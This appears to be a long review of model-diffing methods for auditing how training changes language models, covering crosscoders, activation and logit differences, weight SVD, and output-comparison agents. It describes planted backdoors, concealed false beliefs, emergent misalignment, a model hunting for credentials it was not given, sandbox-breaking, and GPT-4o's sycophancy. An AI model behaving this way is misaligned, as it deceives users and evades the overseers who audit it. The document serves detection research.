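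In one transcript, the model was hunting for credentials it had not been given. Steering it towards a latent for unsafe and risky code made it refuse to continue. Weakening the latent also stopped the hunt, because the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. If that latent had grown during training, an auditor could not have told from the growth alone whether the model had become more dangerous or more cautious. Searching the training data for the commands and phrases involved was sometimes more useful, since it turned up examples where very similar behaviour had been rewarded.

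Evaluation awareness has continued to grow. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that this had so far had modest effects on its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

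### Crosscoders for three snapshots

Anthropic's method finds latents that grow, but the Mythos Preview result shows that growth is a poor guide to importance. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) measured importance directly at each snapshot. It extended the crosscoder from two models to three snapshots, each with its own encoder and decoder.

They studied pretraining in three open models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. The crosscoders had 16,384 latents and used 400 million tokens from each model's training data. They chose snapshots by looking for sudden changes in the models' middle-layer activations and in their accuracy on subject–verb agreement. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its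 activations kept changing up to 3 trillion, so choosing snapshots by accuracy alone would have missed the later change.

To measure a latent's importance to a task, they start from how strongly the model prefers the wrong next word, given a text x:

m(x) = log p(wrong | x) − log p(correct | x)

The latent's indirect effect, IE, is the amount by which m rises when the latent's activation is set to zero. After "The keys to the cabinet", say a model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.2, so m = log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If zeroing a latent changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, m becomes −0.41, and the latent's indirect effect is 0.98. (In practice the researchers estimate the effect from gradients, which is faster than zeroing thousands of latents in turn.)

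The relative indirect effect for snapshot c is that snapshot's share of the total over all three:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

A latent with effects of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.8 has shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so it mattered little at the first snapshot and most at the second. In Pythia snapshots at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a latent for plural nouns describing people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and a latent for the letters "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. The second latent almost stopped contributing at 4 billion tokens and then became important again, which a comparison of only the first and last snapshots would not have shown.

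The shares don't measure effect size, so a latent with a tiny effect at one snapshot and none at the others looks as specific as an important one. Bayazit and colleagues largely avoid this problem by examining only the ten latents with the largest effects at each snapshot. The formula also ignores the sign of the effect. A latent that helps the model at one snapshot and harms it equally at another gets the same share for both, so the shares don't show a reversal that an auditor would want to know about.

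An auditor could use the method on the stages of post-training as well as on pretraining. But it needs a task with a known right answer and a known wrong answer, each a single token. It could show when a fault appeared if the auditor already knew how to test for that fault, but it would not help find unknown faults.

### Addition across three post-training stages

Researchers can also use snapshots to test whether later training creates new mechanisms or makes better use of existing ones. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues for the second view. It proposes building the difference between a base model and a reasoning model out of understandable parts, then measuring how much of the reasoning model's performance this recovers.

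*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model taken after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The task was to add numbers of two, four or six digits. The correct carries in addition are always known, so a researcher can check whether the model represents them.

He trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a value from a model's activations, to recover the carries. They worked about equally well on the SFT snapshot and the final model, but he did not probe the DPO snapshot. The information was there before reinforcement learning, but he could not show that the models used it. If they did, swapping learned parts of the activations between matched problems should have changed only one digit of the answer. On 64 test pairs, this worked once in the SFT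 snapshot and eight times in the final model. Copying whole activations at a chosen layer never worked.

The models' written reasoning did change. Dalton gave each model's reasoning to the others and asked for a final answer. All three snapshots were about equally good at using a given piece of reasoning, and all three did better with the final model's reasoning than with that of the earlier ones. He also blocked the models' attention to particular steps. Steps involving carries had more influence on what followed in the DPO snapshot and the final model than in the SFT snapshot, although DPO brought no comparable gain in accuracy.

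These results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model to write more useful steps using information it already had. The study covers one simple task. It also has no base model, and Olmo's SFT data included a lot of mathematics and reasoning, so any new mechanism could have arisen during SFT. The final model also failed to finish some answers, and the analysis focuses on the ones it completed.

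### Who has the snapshots

Dalton chose Olmo 3 because it was the only open model with both a reasoning version and a full public history of its post-training. A few other model families come close. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used two sizes of Tülu 3 and one OLMo 2 model, each with public snapshots of the base model and the model after SFT, preference tuning and the last stage. More snapshots are available for pretraining. The Allen Institute publishes 267 from one small model's pretraining and midtraining, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). With only one snapshot per post-training stage, an outsider can tell which stage changed a latent, but not whether the change was sudden or gradual.

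For commercial models, the developer usually has the only copies, and paid access does not include a base model. Outside testers sometimes receive one snapshot before release. The UK AI Security Institute had eight days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that it mentioned being in a test about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic later reported that the released version did so somewhat more often than the version the institute tested. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Everyone else can compare only answers from successive public releases, which may be months of training apart.

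## Narrow test cases and broad updates (late 2025 to 2026)

Nobody has a complete list of what chat tuning changes, so when a crosscoder finds 134 chat-only latents in Gemma, there is no way to tell how many it missed. Model organisms make it possible to check a method's findings, because the people who build them know what behaviour they planted. But most model organisms are narrow fine-tunes of a finished chat model, so a method may find the planted behaviour for reasons that don't apply to a broad update.

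Four kinds of organism recur in this work:

- Synthetic-document organisms learn a false fact from tens of thousands of invented documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F.
- Emergent-misalignment organisms learn from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports.
- Taboo organisms give hints about a secret word but never say it.
- Subliminal-learning organisms pick up a preference, such as a love of cats, from training on nothing but lists of numbers.

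### The Activation Difference Lens

In October 2025, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that needs no trained dictionary and no text about the organism's subject. The researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random texts and subtract their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then average each position j over all N texts:

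δ̄_j = (1/N) Σ (h_tuned,j − h_original,j)

Averaging over many texts shrinks the part of the difference that varies from text to text. Suppose fine-tuning shifts every activation by 0.1 in a "cake" direction, and the rest of the difference has length 1 but points in a random direction for each text. Over 10,000 texts, the random part averages out to about 0.01 (1 divided by the square root of 10,000), while the cake part stays at 0.1.

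The researchers turn the average into words in two ways. The logit lens treats the average as if it came from the model's last layer and lists the tokens it would make likely. Patchscope inserts the average into a prompt in which the model has been repeating single words, and records which word the model produces next. The researchers also steer the model by adding the average at every token, as strongly as they can while keeping the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

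To measure how useful this was, they gave the tokens and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5 and had it describe the fine-tuning. A second model graded the description from 1 to 5. A 2 roughly means that the agent identified the general subject, and higher grades require details. The test covered 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
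|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helps, although for most organisms even the best agent got the subject right and missed much of the detail.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they removed the fine-tuned model's shift along δ̄ and left everything else alone:

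h′ = h_tuned − P(h_tuned − h_original)

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄. This made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. On unrelated web text, it made the Qwen and Llama organisms better, as the overfitting explanation predicts. The Gemma organism got slightly worse there, but about as much as it did when the researchers replaced random directions, so its result doesn't settle the matter.

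They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding only 4,000 web texts to 40,000 synthetic documents substantially weakened the traces, and with 40,000 web texts, no agent averaged above grade 2. This is partly because the organisms had learned less. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline with the first 4,000 texts, and belief in the false facts fell too. The Qwen and Gemma models lost much less of the belief, so a model can keep most of a planted belief while the trace of it fades.

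Mixing in general chat data had less effect on the emergent-misalignment organisms, which were trained on bad advice. They were still misaligned, and the agent with the lens still outscored the agent that had 50 prompts and no lens.

Real broad updates matter more to auditors. The researchers applied the lens to the base and chat versions of one Qwen and two Llama models and found no clear trace of chat tuning. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases from Qwen, including "on this basis" and "under the condition", all at a single token position. They might reflect the post-training data, but that data isn't public, so the researchers couldn't check.

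Between these extremes were three vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical images, food and satellite-type imagery. Their training data was more varied than the organisms', and the traces almost disappeared. The agent still described the training better from the lens alone than it did with 50 prompts and no lens. Giving it both the lens and five prompts made it worse, because it often mentioned the right subject and then got sidetracked by the conversation. (It could not send images, which didn't help.)

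One result seems to point the other way. Minder and colleagues took five synthetic-document organisms on each of two chat models and compared them with the base model instead of the chat model, so that the difference included all of post-training. The agent's grades did not change significantly. This sounds like finding a needle in a haystack, but the two parts of the difference simply add up:

h_organism − h_base = (h_organism − h_chat) + (h_chat − h_base)

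The average is still the sum of two parts, the strong trace of the narrow fine-tune and the effect of the chat tuning, in which the lens had found little to read. The experiment shows that a narrow fine-tune carried out last stays visible on top of broad training, but not that the lens could find a few bad examples scattered through the broad training itself. The researchers concluded that these model organisms are unrealistically easy, and advised mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

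### A crosscoder for small changes

Crosscoders have nearly the opposite weakness. They are biased towards shared concepts, so they tend to miss the small change in activations that a narrow fine-tune makes. *Delta-Crosscoder*, by Aly Kassem and others, modifies crosscoder training to correct this.

It sets aside 20% of the latents for what the models share and leaves the rest for differences, with a separate limit on how many of each can be active. It then adds a term to the loss:

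‖Δ − (D_tuned − D_original) z_Δ‖²

where Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, D_tuned and D_original are the decoders, and z_Δ contains only the latents reserved for differences. A diff-SAE has a similar loss, but here the dictionary must reconstruct the two models as well.

The training text also emphasises the change. The researchers took 200,000 random prompts and had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models over all the answers. If one model tends to drift towards risky investments, some of the text will be about risky investments, even though nobody chose prompts on that subject.

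The evaluation covered the three difference latents with the highest relative decoder norms for each of ten organisms. A method succeeded on an organism if at least one of these latents changed the planted behaviour under steering and was active on relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. In the emergent-misalignment organisms, one latent controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Steering the original model with the harmful-advice latent also made it misaligned, so fine-tuning probably strengthened something already there.

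By default, the training text included the organism's own fine-tuning data, which an auditor would rarely have. Leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively. The researchers also checked for false alarms by comparing a Llama model with an identical copy of itself. All the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the comparison produced no false alarms.

That is reassuring about false alarms when nothing has changed. But after chat tuning, the new loss term would also emphasise all the intended changes, and the top three latents would probably not cover them.

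### Counting the words that training made likelier

The lens gave more relevant words when Minder and colleagues applied it to later layers, and the last layer was best. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, went one step further and compared the outputs. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. For each token v after a text x, Diff Mining calculates

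Δ_v(x) = logit_tuned(v | x) − logit_original(v | x)

It does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts and lists the 100 tokens that have risen most at each position. It then returns the tokens that appear most often across these 30,000 lists. In the cake organism, "Technique" ranked first, appearing in 20.1% of the lists.

A token's probability can rise a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the token will still hardly ever appear in an answer. Such a token would rank high in this count, so the method can find a trace that sampling answers would miss. The method needs the logits for the whole vocabulary but no access to the models' internals, and both models must use the same tokens.

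Kocher and colleagues tested it on versions of the cake organism whose training data was diluted with up to two web texts for every synthetic document. At every dilution, the method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent using those tokens scored higher. This is good evidence that diluted traces can still be readable. However, it comes from one planted subject in one small Qwen model, and the comparison used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than the Patchscope version.

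A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model organism from an auditing game, in which teams try to discover what is wrong with a model. Its builders trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, then trained it further to hide them. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" matched a belief that reward models give higher scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, and "Kotlin" matched one about code in that programming language. "AI" ranked first, which fits the overall theme of the beliefs.

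The choice of text affected which beliefs appeared. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched one about probabilities. An auditor would need to try many kinds of text to find beliefs this specific. The researchers also had the list of 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. Someone without the list who saw "population" among the top tokens would still have to work out that the model tends to put a country's population in parentheses.

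With so many beliefs in one model, a single list becomes a jumble. The researchers therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of logit increases M (one row per position in the text, one column per token) as a product of two smaller tables:

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each group at each position. For an organism trained on false facts about cakes and Python comments, one group contained baking words and another contained mostly coding words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. So even with only two planted subjects, an auditor would have to recognise and discard by-products of the training format.

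When Kocher and colleagues diluted the fine-tuning data with more web text, pornographic words often increased as well. They suggested that the web text contained such words, or that earlier instruction tuning had suppressed them and further training on web text let them return. An auditor who found these words might reasonably suspect a serious fault and spend days investigating it.

The researchers also examined a broader update, a Llama model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 model. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright". These tokens reflect the training well, since reasoning models write this way, but they were predictable and don't show whether the model also learned something rarer.

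### Describing the difference in sentences

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) produces sentences, which need less interpretation than lists of tokens. It uses one language model to turn an activation into a short description and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain the information needed to reconstruct the activation.

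Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave these systems the difference between two models' activations. The systems had not been trained for this, so the researchers first tested whether they could handle arithmetic on activations, using word analogies of the form "king minus man plus woman". At the most informative position, the descriptions included the right answer 80–87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word.

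They then described how Taboo organisms differed from the original models, using 20 organisms for each of four models. The descriptions included the secret word for most organisms. The clearest signal came from tokens before the user's message, so an auditor could read it without asking the model anything. A few successes were flukes, because the descriptions included "book" for nearly every organism, including the one whose secret word was "book".

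On three emergent-misalignment organisms, the NLA's average grade was 2.67, compared with 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens and 3.18 for activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. An agent with five prompts and no access to activations scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions tended to begin with the genre of the text, such as a "blog-style article", and mention the subject only in passing. The agent reading them mistook the genre for the main finding.

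Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning on word analogies and six Taboo organisms, with a bonus for naming the right word. On seven organisms outside the training set, this raised the share of descriptions naming the secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

In the same study, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B still worked on the lightly tuned organisms but became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, whose developers had continued pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code and then repeated the instruction tuning. That update is much larger than ordinary chat tuning, so the limit lies somewhere between the two. A translator trained on the reference model may fail on the updates that most need explaining.

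Even in the narrow model organisms, much of the change did not appear on neutral text. The Taboo fine-tunes moved activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the guessing game as on neutral prompts. Methods that rely on random text therefore detect only the part of the change that extends beyond the planted subject, which may be very small when the behaviour is well contained.

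### Looking at the weights

The difference between two models' weights doesn't depend on any text. It is a set of large tables of numbers, and singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to break each table into simple pieces, ordered by size:

W_tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction, v, and writes to one output direction, u, with a strength given by its singular value, σ. If the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first piece accounts for 97% of the squared change (100 out of 103), and an auditor who understands it understands most of the update. Ten pieces of strength 3.2 produce about the same total squared change, but each accounts for only 10% of it.

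Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that the top singular vectors of the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base often corresponded to newly learned behaviours. They monitored how closely the model's activations aligned with these vectors. In models with a secret trigger that switched off their safety training, this stopped up to 100% of attacks with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of ordinary inputs, a result that no method that averages over random text could achieve.

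They also examined instruction-tuned OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, whose post-training was broad. The top directions corresponded to subjects that the developers seemed to have emphasised, including marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. This is the best evidence here that a broad update can contain readable individual directions. It doesn't show how many other subjects the same updates contained, because there is no known list of those subjects to check the results against.

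AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviours, does have a clean base model. One way to use SVD on it is rank truncation, which keeps only the largest components of the weight difference in the hope that they contain the planted behaviour. This improved detection for organisms trained on synthetic documents, but detection stayed near the baseline for those trained by transcript distillation, which uses example conversations that display the behaviour.

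Both groups have one planted behaviour each, so the number of behaviours can't explain the gap. The training data is a more likely explanation. Synthetic documents repeatedly cover the same subject, while conversations that display a behaviour such as excessive deference can be about anything, and much of what the model learns from them is how to converse. If so, a fine-tune with a narrow purpose can still leave a scattered trace.

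### One direction or many

These results bear on a common argument for why success on model organisms might not carry over to broad post-training. The examples in a narrow fine-tune have something in common, so training keeps pushing the model the same way and leaves one dominant direction. Broad post-training includes mathematics, refusals, formatting and tool use, which push the model in different directions, so no single direction dominates.

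If a fine-tune adds a vector of length 1 at every token, the average difference also has length 1. Suppose broad training instead teaches 100 behaviours, each adding a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction at 1% of tokens. Each behaviour then contributes 0.01 to the average, which is no larger than the random variation left over in the earlier example with 10,000 texts. A fault active at one token in 10,000 contributes 0.0001.

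The experiments with the lens fit this account well. Traces faded as the data became more varied, and hardly any remained after chat tuning. The AuditBench results also fit if "narrow" refers to how uniform the data is. But the account still allows broad updates to be readable. Diff Mining recovered part of a set of 52 beliefs, SVD found specific subjects in commercial models, and crosscoders had already found readable chat latents in Gemma. Methods that look for several directions can evidently find changes that a single average misses.

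In the broad updates, the top directions found were for hesitation words, marketing and Midjourney prompts, all probably common in the training data. A rare harmful behaviour could still rank far below them. Tests on narrow model organisms provide almost no evidence about whether it would, because the planted behaviour is usually the largest change in those models.

A fairer test would mix the planted behaviour into full post-training, which none of these experiments does. The comparison of organisms with base models comes closest, but the fact was planted last, in a separate round of training on little else. The auditing-game model was trained further after learning its 52 beliefs, but that training was meant to hide them, and the reference was already a finished chat model.

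The Allen Institute's public data and checkpoints for Olmo 3 would make such a test possible. Researchers could add a few hundred faulty conversations to the supervised data, run preference tuning and reinforcement learning as usual, and give auditors only the base model and the final one. A second run without the faulty conversations would show which differences come from ordinary post-training. Varying the number of faulty conversations would show how rare a behaviour can be before each method fails to detect it.

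## Comparing the outputs of successive releases (2026)

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT at the time. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Anyone could see the fault in ordinary answers, without access to the model's weights or activations. In 2026, researchers tested ways to find such changes automatically by comparing the outputs of two releases.

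### What OpenAI's tests missed

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

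The usual evaluations looked good before release, but none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Many users then complained that it endorsed even delusions and destructive ideas, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes.

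The A/B test already compared two models' outputs, but it measured which version users preferred, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. A diff would have described how the answers changed, whether or not users liked the change.

In June 2025, members of Minder and colleagues' team asked in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* whether OpenAI could have avoided the release, and answered "Maybe with model diffing!" This remains a hypothesis, because nobody has published a diff of the April update against the version before it. Detecting the problem might not have stopped the release, since OpenAI overrode a warning from its testers, though a measured increase in flattery would have been harder to dismiss than the testers' feeling.

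### Asking a language model to list the differences

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, by Elias Kempf, Simon Schrodi and others (February 2026), tested a pipeline that needs only the two models' answers:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) reads the two answers and lists how they differ.
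3. A clustering program groups similar differences, ignoring which model each one was about.
4. The language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The researchers discard a group if less than 65% of its differences point to the same model.
5. A judge, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, tests each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. The researchers show it the answers in random order and don't tell it which model the hypothesis names.

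They judged the hypotheses by three criteria: whether a hypothesis holds on new prompts (generalization), whether the difference would matter to a practitioner if it were real (interestingness), and whether the hypothesis has a suitable level of abstraction. For example, "uses '|' more often" is too narrow, and "produces better responses" is too vague. Three language models rated interestingness and abstraction from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

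Generalization has two parts. Of n new prompts, let R be the number on which the judge finds the behaviour more strongly in the predicted model, and W the number on which it finds it more strongly in the other. Then

frequency = (R + W) / n

accuracy = R / (R + W)

Earlier work used a score that is roughly (R − W) / n, where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong predictions across n prompts. This score mixes how often a hypothesis applies with how often it is right when it applies. Suppose one behaviour appears on 50 of 500 prompts, always in the predicted model, and another appears on all 500, in the predicted model 275 times and in the other 225 times. Both hypotheses score 0.1, although the first is always right when it applies and the second is right only 55% of the time.

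The distinction matters for audits, as the results for a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice show. The pipeline produced these hypotheses, among others:

| The fine-tuned model … | Accuracy | Frequency | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 |
| gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 |
| makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 3.33 |

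The older score would rank shorter answers first, at 0.73, and harmful advice last, at 0.03. The interestingness ratings are not a safe replacement, because they rank made-up facts above harmful advice. They also depend on wording. Another hypothesis about the same model, that it gives "counter-intuitive, potentially harmful" advice, received an interestingness rating of 4.33.

That hypothesis came from the SAE-based method the researchers used for comparison. This method runs both models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and ranks that model's latents, so it also works with outputs alone.

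The two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate, frequent and interesting. The language-model pipeline consistently described behaviour at a higher level, and more of its hypotheses passed a check against the answers they were based on. Only this pipeline detected that the average length of the Qwen model's answers had fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

The researchers then compared two real releases, the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview of its successor from September 2025. Both methods found that the preview used more tables. The language-model pipeline described the tables as being used "to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method detected more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed the change. Tables rose from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%, and typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

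Most of the hypotheses about Gemini were less reliable than this one. Their average accuracy was 63% for the language-model pipeline and 72% for the SAE method, compared with more than 87% on the fine-tuned models and 50% for guessing. Differences between successive releases seem to be subtler, or more dependent on the prompt, than those researchers plant.

A third method started from the tokens where the two Gemini versions' predictions differed most, and had a language model compare short continuations from those points. It found little beyond formatting differences, such as whether an equation had one dollar sign or two around it. The same idea had exposed part of a refusal when researchers compared Gemma's base and chat models. The largest differences between two finished assistants may just be in style.

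None of these scores measures what a method missed, because they apply only to hypotheses it has proposed. A method is likely to miss some changes because of the prompts chosen. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) describes how successive Claude models treat tests embedded in code. Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 dropped every test function from a Rust program, and Opus 4.6 kept all 28. Haiku 3 kept all the tests written into Python documentation, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. General chat prompts would rarely reveal these changes, and an auditor who compared only Haiku 3 with Haiku 4.5 would find no change.

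GPT-4o's flattery would have been much easier to detect because it affected ordinary conversations. A pipeline like this would probably have listed it, but it is less certain that anyone would have singled it out among entries about tables and shorter answers.

### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts limits what a comparison can find. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a language-model agent that chooses its own prompts. Each run starts from one of 50 ordinary requests, such as how long to boil an egg. The agent has up to ten turns and can request up to five samples at a time from each model. It reads the answers, forms a hypothesis, and looks for prompts on which the hypothesis fails.

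The agent is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has evidence against this at the 5% significance level, and it may report that it found no difference. If a behaviour appears in all five samples from one model and none of the five from the other, the probability of a split that extreme by chance is 0.8%. But an agent that examines many possible patterns will find some striking differences by chance. Over 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so retesting a hypothesis on new prompts is essential.

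Google DeepMind ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting findings per pair. Some were trivial. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ended every response with a blank line, even when told not to, while 2.5 Flash Lite did not. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash made the hero a man every time and often named him "Elias Thorne", while 2.5 Flash varied both the name and the sex. Gemini 3 Flash was also much better than 2.5 Flash at writing text of an exact length.

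Two of the nine findings concerned dangerous requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make weapons, whereas 3 Pro offered one only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite refused unsafe requests with a stock phrase, but 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes complied, which an auditor would want to follow up. The researchers checked only some of the findings by hand, and the nine they selected don't show how useful the rest were.

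Google DeepMind tested the agent in three ways where it knew the right answer. In the first, both models were the same, so any difference the agent reported was a false positive. Google DeepMind describes the false positive rate as generally low and expects that a separate agent to check hypotheses would lower it further.

For the second test, the researchers used a hidden instruction to plant a behaviour that applied only when a trigger was present. The behaviours were replying in French, avoiding the letter "e" and using British spelling. The triggers ranged from prompts in English, which matched all 50 starting requests, to prompts with spelling errors, which matched none. The agent earned half a point for identifying the trigger and half for the behaviour, with partial credit for a narrower version of either.

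It often succeeded fully or in part. In one run, it reported that a model answered short English prompts in French, but put the limit at about 175 characters when the real rule was fewer than 30 words. In another, where spelling errors triggered British spelling, it found neither the trigger nor the behavior and reported a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?" instead. It was generally better at finding what had changed than at finding what triggered the change. A model given an explicit instruction behaves very consistently, so these tests are probably easier than finding a habit learned in training.

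The third test compared the agent with an almost identical one that could question only the altered model. A single-model auditor often noticed the first set of behaviours because they were conspicuous, so the researchers chose subtler ones: answers about 10% longer, the opposite habit for typesetting mathematics, and the opposite indentation in Python code. The agent with both models nearly always scored higher. That makes sense, because two-space indentation is not strange in itself, and an auditor needs the original model to see that it is new. In one such case, the single-model auditor reported that the model named all its fictional cats and dogs "Barnaby". This may well be true, but it was not the planted change. The test is good evidence that access to the original model helps auditors find subtle changes, but it does not show that they need it to find conspicuous ones.

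### The user-gender model

Both teams failed to find the trained behavior in the same model organism, a version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model trained to assume that the user is a woman. They found many other differences from the original model, and those they checked were real.

The pipeline in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers, repeated itself and made up more facts. Google DeepMind's agent found that the fine-tuned model wrote plain single paragraphs instead of using headings and bullet points, and no longer said it was an AI before responding to safety-critical questions. That last side effect might worry an auditor more than the behaviour the researchers had planted.

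The first team investigated why its pipeline had missed the assumption. When the team asked the model what to wear to a wedding, it did assume the user was female, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out the assumption. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed the user was female, and the models did not differ significantly. A larger test on 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

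The signal was therefore tiny. If the other prompts never brought out the assumption, a run on 500 prompts would contain about two answers that showed it, and the original model would produce about as many. The judge would detect a difference in length on about 415 of the same prompts. The judge was also inconsistent. In two answers about travel to Morocco, it treated the phrase "especially for women" once as an assumption about the user and once as general advice. No ranking method could have made this comparison work, because almost none of the answers showed the assumption.

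The agent's failure is different, since it could have asked about wedding clothes. Its instructions probably made this less likely, because they told it to finish once it had confirmed a difference. A run that began with a question about an egg or a cover letter could confirm that the answers were shorter and stop. If only 1% of runs reached the gender assumption before finding something else, 50 runs would have a 39% chance of finding it. Giving each new run a list of earlier findings and telling it to look for something else might help.

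Google DeepMind argues that the organism failed, rather than the agent. Its researchers suspect that many organisms are slightly "lobotomized" by their training, with side effects more noticeable than the intended behaviour. A reader of their post pointed out that the training examples were short and unlike ordinary chatbot answers, which would explain the terse style. The reader suggested giving the original model a hidden instruction that the user is female and training the organism on the resulting answers, so that little else changes. Another reader had seen diffing agents find side effects on AuditBench too.

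The argument is right about the test. An organism with several large unintended changes can't be used to test whether an agent would find the intended one in isolation, and the agent shouldn't be penalised for reporting true differences. But the argument is much weaker as a defence of the agent for auditing real models. Full post-training also changes length, formatting and tone, and nobody will remove those changes first to make a fault easier to find. In this respect, the flawed organism resembles a broad update more closely than a well-made organism would.

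### Outputs compared with internals

An output method can find a behaviour only if a prompt triggers it and a sampled answer shows it. Agents help when few prompts trigger the behaviour but those prompts do so reliably, because agents can search for them. They help less when even the right prompt triggers the behaviour only occasionally. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that none of five sampled answers will be harmful.

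If the trigger is a secret phrase, an agent would have to guess it. Methods that compare activations usually have the same problem. For example, the researchers who isolated a sleeper agent's latents by stage-wise diffing had the trigger in their data. Comparing weights does not require knowing the trigger.

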